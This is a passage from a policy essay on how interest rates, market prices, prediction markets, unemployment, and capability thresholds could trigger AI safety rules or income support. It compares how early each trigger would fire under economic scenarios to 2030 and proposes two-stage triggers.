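The formula also explains why share prices are harder to interpret. If growth continues steadily, the whole stock market is worth 1 / (r − g) times its yearly dividends. When σ is 1, r − g equals ρ, so faster growth doesn't change the multiple, because investors discount dividends more heavily by enough to offset their faster growth. When σ is 0.5, raising growth from 1% to 30% cuts the multiple from 50 to about 3. Expecting extinction would lower share prices too. A particular AI company could still do well by taking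 a larger share of the economy's profits.

A high interest rate could mean that investors expect either abundance or extinction. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that in a standard model "doom" and "bliss" affect prices in exactly the same way, because money stops mattering after either one. A government that saw rates soar would therefore need other evidence to decide whether to plan for dividends or stop a training run.

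Rates might also stay low despite high expectations. Uncertainty makes people save more in case things go badly, which lowers the rate:

r = ρ + g / σ − Var / (2σ²)

Var is the variance of growth. With σ at 1 and expected growth of 7%, the rate would be 8% without uncertainty, but only 3.5% if growth had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Wachter and Wachter reach a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model based on the AI industry's investment. They find that if investors expected long-term growth of about 7%, with substantial risk, the safe interest rate would rise by only about half a percentage point.

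Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that economic growth can mean more of the same goods or entirely new ones. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep money valuable no matter how wealthy people became. For example, someone who expects to be able to buy an extra 30 years of healthy life in 2040 has a good reason to save for it.

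In January 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was decades away or the markets were badly wrong. The puzzle remained in March 2026, when Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations did not yet show in interest rates (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). If the markets are wrong, a trigger based on interest rates would fire only after investors changed their minds, which might be no earlier than a trigger based on economic statistics would fire.

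### How bond yields have responded to new models

Interest rates have so far fallen, on average, after major AI model releases. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that yields on US government bonds (the interest that buyers earn) fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around major releases in 2023 and 2024. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) extended the study to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Average falls still exceeded 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks.

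Andrews and Farboodi also separated good news about AI progress from bad, using Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 good-news releases. To check whether this was chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Over the 15 trading days either side of each release, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability of such an extreme result was 0.7% for the good-news releases and 98% for the others.

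This is fairly good evidence that bond investors respond to AI news, but the sample is small. More than half of the releases came in 2025, often so close together that their effects overlap, and leaving out certain sets of two or three dates makes the result statistically insignificant.

In the simple model, the 2026 result means that the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for faster AI progress to do either. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a different explanation, in which AI improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. That should also make insurance against an American default cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of that insurance. Other economists suggest that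 AI's gains go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of them by buying safe bonds.

Long-term rates fell slightly with each impressive model release, so they would have moved away from the threshold of a law that waited for them to rise. A law triggered by falling rates wouldn't work much better, because ordinary economic news can move yields by 0.1 percentage points within days. The direction may also depend on the kind of model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

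Share prices did not give a clearer signal either. Andrews and Farboodi found that Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 moved little around the releases compared with other dates.

### When the policy changes the price

A trigger based on a market price can prevent that price from settling. Suppose a company's shares are worth 100 without a special tax and 80 with it, and the tax starts if the share price reaches 90. If the shares trade at 90 or more, the tax will start, so they are worth only 80 and nobody should pay that much. If they trade below 90, there will be no tax, so they are worth 100 and buyers will bid the price up.

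If the tax takes 20% of a company's value, a company worth less than 90 before tax stays below the threshold of 90. One worth more than 112.5 stays above it even after the tax, because 80% of 112.5 is 90. Any company in between has no consistent price. If traders thought the government had an even chance of applying the tax, the price of a company worth 100 before tax could settle at exactly 90, and the government could not use it to decide whether to apply the tax.

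The reverse problem occurs when a policy pushes the price further in the direction it was already going. Suppose a rule that keeps out new competitors takes effect when an established developer's price reaches 90, and the rule raises the developer's value from 80 to 100. A price of 100 with the rule and a price of 80 without it would both match the developer's value, so a rumour or a wealthy buyer could determine whether the rule takes effect.

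Economists found these problems in other fields long before anyone proposed AI triggers. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) examined proposals for central banks to react to private inflation forecasts. If the policy worked perfectly, forecasters would always predict the target inflation rate, and their forecasts would no longer help the bank decide what to do.

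*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) studies bank supervisors and company directors who use share prices to decide when to intervene. Suppose help would raise a weak bank's value from 85 to 95. If traders expect the help, the weak bank's shares trade at 95, the same as those of a healthy bank that needs none. The supervisor can tell the two banks apart only with its own information, so share prices can supplement inspections but not replace them.

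The closest parallel is a bank bond that converts into shares when the bank is in trouble. In *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (2015), Sundaresan and Wang found that if conversion happens when the share price falls to a set level, the shares have a single consistent price only if conversion transfers no value between shareholders and bondholders. That condition rules out using conversion to punish managers for taking too much risk. Similarly, a tax on AI companies or a limit on their training has to transfer value to achieve anything.

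Banks have mostly tied these bonds' triggers to accounting figures, which avoids the circularity but can make them act late. Credit Suisse reported capital of 14.1% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022, twice the 7% that would have triggered some of its bonds. It needed a rescue less than three months later. The accounting trigger was never reached, and the Swiss regulator used a separate power to wipe out about 16 billion francs of bonds.

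The circularity hardly matters if the policy has little effect on the price. A high AI valuation could safely prompt a government to register people for income support or hire inspectors, since neither would cost AI companies much.

### Bores's equity warrants

A government can also collect some of a company's gains without a sudden tax at a threshold. Bores's AI dividend would get some of its money from warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Bores wants that price set so high that the warrants would pay off only if AI companies were "wildly successful at replacing human labor".

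Suppose a company has 100 shares that trade at 50, and the government holds warrants to buy 25 new ones at 90 each. If the government uses them, its payment goes into the company, but the existing shareholders then own a smaller part of it.

| Value per share without the warrants | Does the government buy? | Share price afterwards | Government's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | No | 80 | 0 |
| 90 | Makes no difference | 90 | 0 |
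| 100 | Yes | 98 | 200 |
| 200 | Yes | 178 | 2,200 |

The warrants take nothing at 90 and a fifth of any value above it, but the 20% tax would take 18 per share as soon as it applied at 90. Because the cost of the warrants rises gradually, each value of the company has one consistent share price. A tax on only the value above 90 would have the same advantage.

However, warrants avoid only part of the problem. If a law also used the share price to trigger the dividend or a safety rule, the circularity could return. Bores's dividend depends on labour-market indicators instead, so the warrants could be valuable while no payments were due, or worthless when unemployment was high. Share prices can also rise without AI replacing anyone, as Nvidia's did when Huang returned.

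The government would also have to decide when to use the warrants. Suppose they let it buy Nvidia shares at 60% of their October peak. Using them at the peak would have gained 40% of the peak price per share. Using them six weeks later would have gained nothing, and using them after the 33% rebound would have gained about 10% of the peak price.

The basic idea has a good precedent. When the US government guaranteed loans to the car maker Chrysler in 1980, it received warrants to buy 14.4 million shares at $13 each. Chrysler recovered and asked the government to give up the warrants, then bought them back for $311 million in 1983. More recently, Fortune (2026) reported a Cato Institute estimate that the government holds stakes in 20 private companies, some of them through warrants.

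### Prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, traders are giving the event roughly a 30% chance. A law could use a contract on the exact outcome lawmakers cared about, such as unemployment above 7% a year from now. In the month-by-month example, unemployment reached 7% at month 21, so traders who predicted this a year ahead could have triggered payments at month 9, before the layoffs began.

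The price of a contract on a distant event has to allow for interest. At 4% a year, a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents today, so a contract on an event with an even chance would trade at about 34 cents unless the market paid interest on deposits. Few people want to lock up money for that long. On real-money sites such as Polymarket, questions that resolve soon have attracted more attention, such as which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of the month.

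Metaculus has long-range questions, but its users don't bet money. Andrews and Farboodi used a question about when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, control a robot and do well on tests of knowledge. The forecast date moved later around 13 of the 30 releases up to December 2025. Yet around those same releases, forecasts on other questions, such as whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, moved towards faster progress on average. Two triggers based on reasonable questions about the same technology could therefore have moved in opposite directions.

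Using prediction markets as triggers can also be circular. Suppose a major AI disaster has a 40% chance without a safeguard and a 10% chance with it, and the safeguard starts when the market odds reach 30%. Market odds of 40% would start the safeguard, making the actual chance 10%, while market odds of 10% would leave it off, making the actual chance 40%.

One solution is to sell contracts on the chance of disaster without the safeguard, and refund every bet if the safeguard starts. If that chance is 40%, the correct price is 40% whether or not traders expect the safeguard to start. But if traders are sure that a price above 30% will start the safeguard, they expect their money back at any higher price and have no reason to be careful. To keep them careful, the government would sometimes have to leave the safeguard off despite a high price, which would be hard to defend when lives were at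 stake. Market triggers are better suited to income support, because the payments would probably change unemployment much less than a safeguard would change the risk of disaster.

### Manipulation and inside information

For *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter offered some traders in a laboratory market extra money for pushing the price up. The price stayed as accurate as before, because the other traders adjusted the prices they would accept. A manipulator has to offer bad deals to move the price, and well-informed traders can profit by taking them.

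A market price is a reliable trigger only if enough informed traders are paying attention. Rasooly and Rozzi, in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), made random trades in 817 online markets and found that the effects had partly faded but were still detectable 60 days later. Markets with more traders were harder to move. In the 2012 American election, one trader on the site Intrade lost about $4 million betting on Mitt Romney, whose odds there stayed higher than on another exchange, Betfair.

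An AI developer could easily afford such losses to keep the odds below a threshold that would block its next release. By May, Anthropic was already taking in about $3.9 billion a month, and for a company of that size, $4 million or even $40 million would be a small expense. The bond market is far too large to manipulate this way, which is the main advantage of interest rates over prediction markets.

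Employees who know about unreleased models could make prediction markets more accurate by betting in them. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. If some of them had bet on a jump in AI's hacking ability, the odds could have moved well before the announcement. Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields usually started falling 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release, and they note that some outsiders test models early. This is what one would expect if information were leaking, though it doesn't prove that anyone traded on a leak.

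Relying on insiders has drawbacks. Many of these trades would break the employees' contracts or the law, and a developer that enforced its rules well would remove the early signal. Other traders may also leave a market if they expect to lose to insiders. Shortly before American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an anonymous Polymarket account bet that he would lose power, and it made roughly $400,000. The bets raised suspicions of inside information, but the price alone couldn't show whether the buyer knew something or was guessing. A government watching the odds in AI markets would have the same difficulty.

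### Bets that no winner could collect

Prediction markets can't measure the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. A contract that paid $1 if AI killed everyone would be worth almost nothing even if traders thought extinction was likely. Betting on survival doesn't solve this. A contract that pays $1 in 2036 if humanity survives would have the same price as a safe bond that pays $1 in 2036, whether the risk of extinction was 1% or 90%, because the buyer has to survive to use either payout.

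People who expect extinction can bet on it only by receiving the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. If Yudkowsky values money in 2030 at 2% less for each year of waiting, he gains on average if the chance of survival, S, satisfies

2S / 1.02¹³ < 1, so S < 65%

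The bet is effectively a loan at about 5.5% a year after inflation. If many people borrowed on these terms because they feared extinction, interest rates would rise, as Chow and colleagues predict. Winners could still collect after a smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack that costs $100 billion, so an ordinary prediction market could work for those.

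## Which triggers would fire first under different paths of AI progress

How early a trigger fires depends on the order in which AI's abilities, profits and job losses arrive. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths for the American economy up to the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September. The scenarios are not predictions, and the paper doesn't assign them probabilities.

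### How the model works

The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks and divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, about 62% of the total, have management, professional, sales and office jobs that AI can affect. AI can't affect the other workers' jobs, because the model leaves out advances in robotics.

When AI takes over cognitive tasks, output rises and employers need fewer cognitive workers. Because those workers' wages fall only slowly, some also lose their jobs. They then have to look for work in other occupations, where demand is growing but they find it hard to get hired.

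AI raises the economy's overall productivity by roughly

labour's share of income × tasks AI affects × share of those tasks done with AI × gain per task

In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, or about 3%, where 0.45 is the natural log of 1.57, for a 57% gain. GDP rises by more, 8.3%, mainly because higher returns lead people to invest in more equipment.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
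|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share automated, with no worker involved | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
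| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, unemployment is 17.9% among cognitive workers and 11.9% among all workers, which is the figure an unemployment trigger would normally use. Press accounts have differed over whether the 17.9% applies to everyone.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected from AI. When they put the answers into the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, about 10% of respondents held views that matched the extreme scenario. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already happening.

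### The scenarios year by year

The paper gives numerical results only for the start of 2030 and shows earlier years in charts. In the next table, the 2030 rows come from the paper, and the rows marked "about" are estimates. AI's share of tasks follows from the paper's adoption curves. The growth and labour-share estimates come from its equations, with growth scaled to match the published results. The unemployment estimates assume that unemployment rises in proportion to AI's share of tasks.

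| Scenario | Start of | Tasks done with AI | Growth over the previous year | Unemployment | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2028 | About 2% | About 2.2% | About 3.8% | About 60% |
| Modest | 2029 | About 3% | About 2.3% | About 3.9% | About 60% |
| Modest | 2030 | 4% | 2.4% | 3.9% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 2028 | About 4% | About 3% | About 4.0% | About 59% |
| Substantial | 2029 | About 7% | About 4% | About 4.2% | About 58% |
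| Substantial | 2030 | 12% | 5.4% | 4.6% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | 2028 | About 7% | About 6% | About 5.5% | About 56% |
| Extreme | 2029 | About 17% | About 11% | About 8.2% | About 51% |
| Extreme | 2030 | 30% | 15.4% | 11.9% | 45.2% |

Unemployment passes 10% only in the extreme scenario, around the middle of 2029. That date depends little on the method used to estimate it. If the rate were anywhere between 6% and 9% at the start of 2029 and then rose steadily, it would cross 10% between May and September.

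The unemployment rate doesn't reach the 14.8% of April 2020 before the scenario ends. If it kept rising at the 2029 pace, it would reach that level in autumn 2030. Anthropic's highest level of support, which starts above historical peaks, would therefore not begin by 2030 even in an economy growing by 15% a year.

In the substantial scenario, unemployment stays below 5%. The Sahm rule would probably not fire either, because it needs a rise of half a point within about a year and the largest yearly rise is about 0.4 points. Yet GDP would be growing faster than in any year of the 1990s internet boom, and cognitive employment would have fallen by 3.9%.

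### When wages fall instead of employment

The unemployment figures depend heavily on how quickly cognitive workers' pay adjusts. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap between actual pay and the level that would clear the market closes each year. They also ran the extreme scenario with other speeds:

| How pay adjusts | Unemployment, all workers | Cognitive wages compared with no AI |
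|---|---|---|
| At once | 3.1% | −42.2% |
| Half the gap each year | 11.9% | −11.5% |
| A tenth of the gap each year | 15.2% | +2.8% |

Whether a 10% unemployment trigger fires depends on how employers adjust pay. If pay adjusts at once, unemployment is lower than it would have been without AI, and the trigger never fires, even though most workers have taken an enormous pay cut. If pay hardly adjusts, unemployment passes its 2020 peak by 2030.

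Labour's share of income depends much less on this. It ends up at about 45% in all three versions, judging by the paper's figures for wages, jobs and output. A trigger set at 55% would fire in the first half of 2028 in the extreme scenario, about a year before unemployment reached 10%, and would not fire by 2030 in the other two scenarios. It would respond to the pay cuts that an unemployment trigger would miss. But statisticians publish labour's share later than the unemployment rate and revise it, so a law would have to specify which release of the figure to use.

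### Profits and ownership

The model assumes perfect competition and has no individual firms, so no company in it earns a windfall. But the paper's figures for capital income show what share of the gains one company would need to reach the Windfall Clause's threshold of 1% of world output. In the extreme scenario, if only the United States had an AI boom, world output in 2030 might be about $142 trillion, which would put the threshold at $1.4 trillion. Owners of capital would earn about $7.6 trillion more than without AI, after replacing worn-out equipment. One company would need nearly a fifth of that, which is possible if it dominates the market.

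In the substantial scenario the extra income is only about $1.7 trillion, and a company would need more than three-quarters of it. In the modest scenario, all of the extra capital income in the United States would be too little. (A company could reach the threshold more easily if it also earned a lot abroad, though an AI boom abroad would raise the threshold too.)

The extreme scenario supports the case for a public stake, because total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI and owners of capital receive nearly all of the increase in GDP. But the earlier proposals would provide much less than cognitive workers would lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping these workers' income at its no-AI level would take about 9% of GDP, or roughly $4 trillion a year. A 4% payout from Senator Sanders's fund at June 2026 valuations would provide $280 billion, so AI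 shares would have to become about 14 times as valuable for the payout to cover the full amount.

### Capability thresholds in the three scenarios

All three scenarios start from the same measurements in mid-2026. By then Anthropic had added its biology safeguards, and a model had set off Google DeepMind's alert. METR later judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI research too. So every path starts with these thresholds already passed, including the modest one, where the economy barely changes.

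That means that, although useful for safety, they are nearly useless for predicting unemployment, because the same test result is consistent with an unemployment rate of either 3.9% or 11.9% in 2030.

A higher threshold, such as OpenAI's for fully automated AI research, might separate the paths better. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably need AI that improves itself, so in that scenario a model would presumably cross the threshold well before 2030. The modest scenario doesn't require any model to cross it.

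### A fourth path: AI research first

The model can't show what happens if AI research speeds up sharply before other work changes. AI adds to research in the model mainly by making the economy richer, which enlarges research budgets, and physical tasks still hold research back. Even in the extreme scenario, AI's help with research leaves the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030. Korinek and colleagues say this figure is probably too low because they left out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other.

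The AI Futures Project forecasts almost the opposite. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down much. They roughly mean a system that a company would fire all its human researchers to keep, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

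Their methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate of the current speed-up | February 2027 (median), or later if it also has to match a slower pace in May 2026 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending how much each gain in general ability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
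| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

These methods agree less strongly than the table suggests, because several of them use the same evidence from Anthropic. The forecasts have also changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly changed. Their median dates for an easier milestone, the automation of programming, ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. At that time, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now think METR found in November.

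In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario *AI 2027*. They later raised that figure to about 75%. But based on their reading of METR's report, AI's contribution to research is now five months ahead of the scenario.

Suppose a company automates its research with a new model in September 2027, and the rest follows the earlier month-by-month example. The company releases the model in January 2028, so for the first four months only a trigger that applies to internal use could act on it. Layoffs begin in September 2028. Unemployment reaches 10% in mid-2029 if it rises at the faster speed, or in April 2030 at the slower one.

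### Reasons to expect less

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes both the speed-up and what would follow from it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. If compute for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone could have made progress about 24% faster. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more compute.

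He also doubts the staff's estimates, which reached 12 times their normal speed in October. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40%, which he converts to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That figure understates AI's total help, because OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to avoid going back to an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than to no AI. The survey is still a good reason to distrust the highest estimates.

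Tadepalli's more important point for economic triggers is that automating AI research may not lead quickly to automating everything else, because other jobs may need data that AI companies can't easily collect. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI research to be automated sooner, but thinks a shortage of computing power could still prevent runaway progress afterwards. Roughly doubling the speed of research without hitting that limit rules out only the strongest version of that argument.

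Evidence from inside OpenAI and Google also suggests that everyday work is harder for AI than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's task lengths with data on how staff at both companies use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the forecast lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for slow diffusion. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The modest scenario matches their view most closely. If they are right, a company could automate its research in 2027 and unemployment could still be about 4% in 2030. The fourth path may therefore turn into any of the other three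 once the new models are in use outside the company.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### Six instruments on four paths

To compare the instruments, suppose these rules are in force by January 2027:

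- Companies must test a model before staff use it widely, and a safeguard starts if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.
- A government agency reviews each advanced model before release.
- Income support starts when any AI developer is worth $5 trillion, about three times Anthropic's value after its first day of trading.
- Income support starts when unemployment reaches 10%.
- AI companies have signed the Windfall Clause, and the comparison uses its 1% threshold.
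- The public owns a large share of AI companies, as in Sanders's bill.

The first two rules count as early if they take effect before the danger arises, and the others count as early if money can reach people before large job losses. "Never" means not before 2030. These verdicts are inferences from the scenarios and forecasts above, since neither Korinek and colleagues nor the AI Futures Project tested the instruments.

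| Instrument | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | AI research first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before internal use | Early: 2026 models may already have crossed the threshold | Early: same reason | Early: AI probably has to speed up research before growth takes off | Early, if a bad result stops staff from using the model |
| Review at release | Early for misuse by customers | Early for misuse by customers | Late: the model may already have helped build its successor | Late: research speeds up before any release |
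| Market price | Never, unless there is a bubble | Early if investors expect one company to dominate; otherwise never | Early: investors should expect the profits before they arrive | Early for payments once the news is out, but too late for a safeguard |
| Unemployment | Never: 3.9% in 2030 | Never: 4.6% in 2030 | Late: mid-2029, after many people have lost their jobs | Late: 2029 or 2030, or never if diffusion is slow |
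| Windfall profits | Never: the gains are too small | Never, unless one company takes most of the gains | Late: the accounts come out after the profits, and competition could prevent a windfall | Late: the company earns nothing until it sells something |
| Public stake | Early, but AI adds little to its value | Early, but the dividend is small | Early if Congress has approved payments, but far too small to replace wages | Early for ownership, late for cash if the company reinvests |

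The test before internal use is the only safety instrument that would act early on all four paths, but it has to measure abilities that Kinniment and colleagues found increasingly hard to measure. A review at release is easier to organise and might be enough on the first two paths.

The unemployment trigger for income support would not fire in the modest scenario, and it should not. It would also not fire in the substantial scenario, where some people lose their careers but the national unemployment rate hardly moves. It is less clear that this is the right result, though ordinary unemployment insurance would help many of these people without any trigger.

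### Preparing first and paying later

A two-stage trigger could use a capability threshold to start building the payment system and an economic indicator to start the payments. This would avoid paying people because of an AI's test score, while letting payments start quickly if jobs disappeared.

Suppose a law already in force in 2026 had two stages. The first fires when independent evaluators find it plausible that AI has doubled the pace of progress at a leading developer. The government then spends 12 months building the system, registering recipients and setting up powers to collect payroll records. The second fires when unemployment reaches 7%. As in the earlier example, the figure takes a month to publish and the first payment another two. METR's November report would have met the first condition. In the extreme scenario, using the same unemployment estimates as above, the dates would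 be:

| | With early preparation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation starts | November 2026 | September 2028 |
| System ready | November 2027 | September 2029 |
| Unemployment reaches 7% | August 2028 | August 2028 |
| Payments start | November 2028 | November 2029 |
| Unemployment by then | 7.8% | 11.4% |

People who lost their jobs in August 2028 would wait 3 months instead of 15. Preparation also makes a lower threshold more useful, because people would get money slightly later under a 7% trigger with no system in place than under a 10% trigger with one.

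In the modest and substantial scenarios, the second stage would never fire, and the government would have prepared for a disruption that didn't come. The direct cost might be tolerable. Building the system for a hypothetical $2 billion would cost about as much as three days of paying every unemployed person $1,500 a month when unemployment is 7.8%.

Keeping an unused system working is harder. If 10% of recipients' bank details or addresses changed each year and nobody updated them, 27% would be out of date after three years. Staff would leave, and a legislature looking for savings could easily close the programme just before people needed it. Using the same system for ordinary unemployment benefits or tax refunds would keep the records current and give the agency regular practice.

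Another weakness in this example is that the first stage measures AI research, while the payments depend on jobs throughout the economy. If Tadepalli is right that the two can diverge widely, the preparation could start years too early. A test of ordinary office work would match the payments more closely. Korinek and colleagues' survey asked about suitable tasks, such as doing a small business's monthly bookkeeping and negotiating a routine contract. But developers have less reason to publish careful results for bookkeeping than for research, so the government might have to pay for the tests.

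High unemployment alone should be enough to start both the preparation and the payments under a two-stage law. If the AI boom collapsed and caused an ordinary recession, people would need support whether or not a model had passed a capability test. Crossing the capability threshold should only start the preparation earlier.

Safety powers need different treatment because a safeguard that waited for the second stage would start in August 2028 at the earliest, about a year after several of the AI Futures Project's dates for a superhuman AI researcher. Even 12 months of preparation could be too long, since a safeguard ready in November 2027 would come after some of those dates. The legal power to stop a model's internal use, and the inspectors to enforce it, would have to exist before the capability trigger fired.

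The second stage could also fail to trigger if wages fell instead of employment. Adding labour's share of income as an alternative indicator, with a threshold of 55%, would cover that case. It would also start payments a few months earlier in the extreme scenario, if the statistics came out promptly. The law would need to specify in advance how the share is measured, to avoid a dispute like Argentina's.
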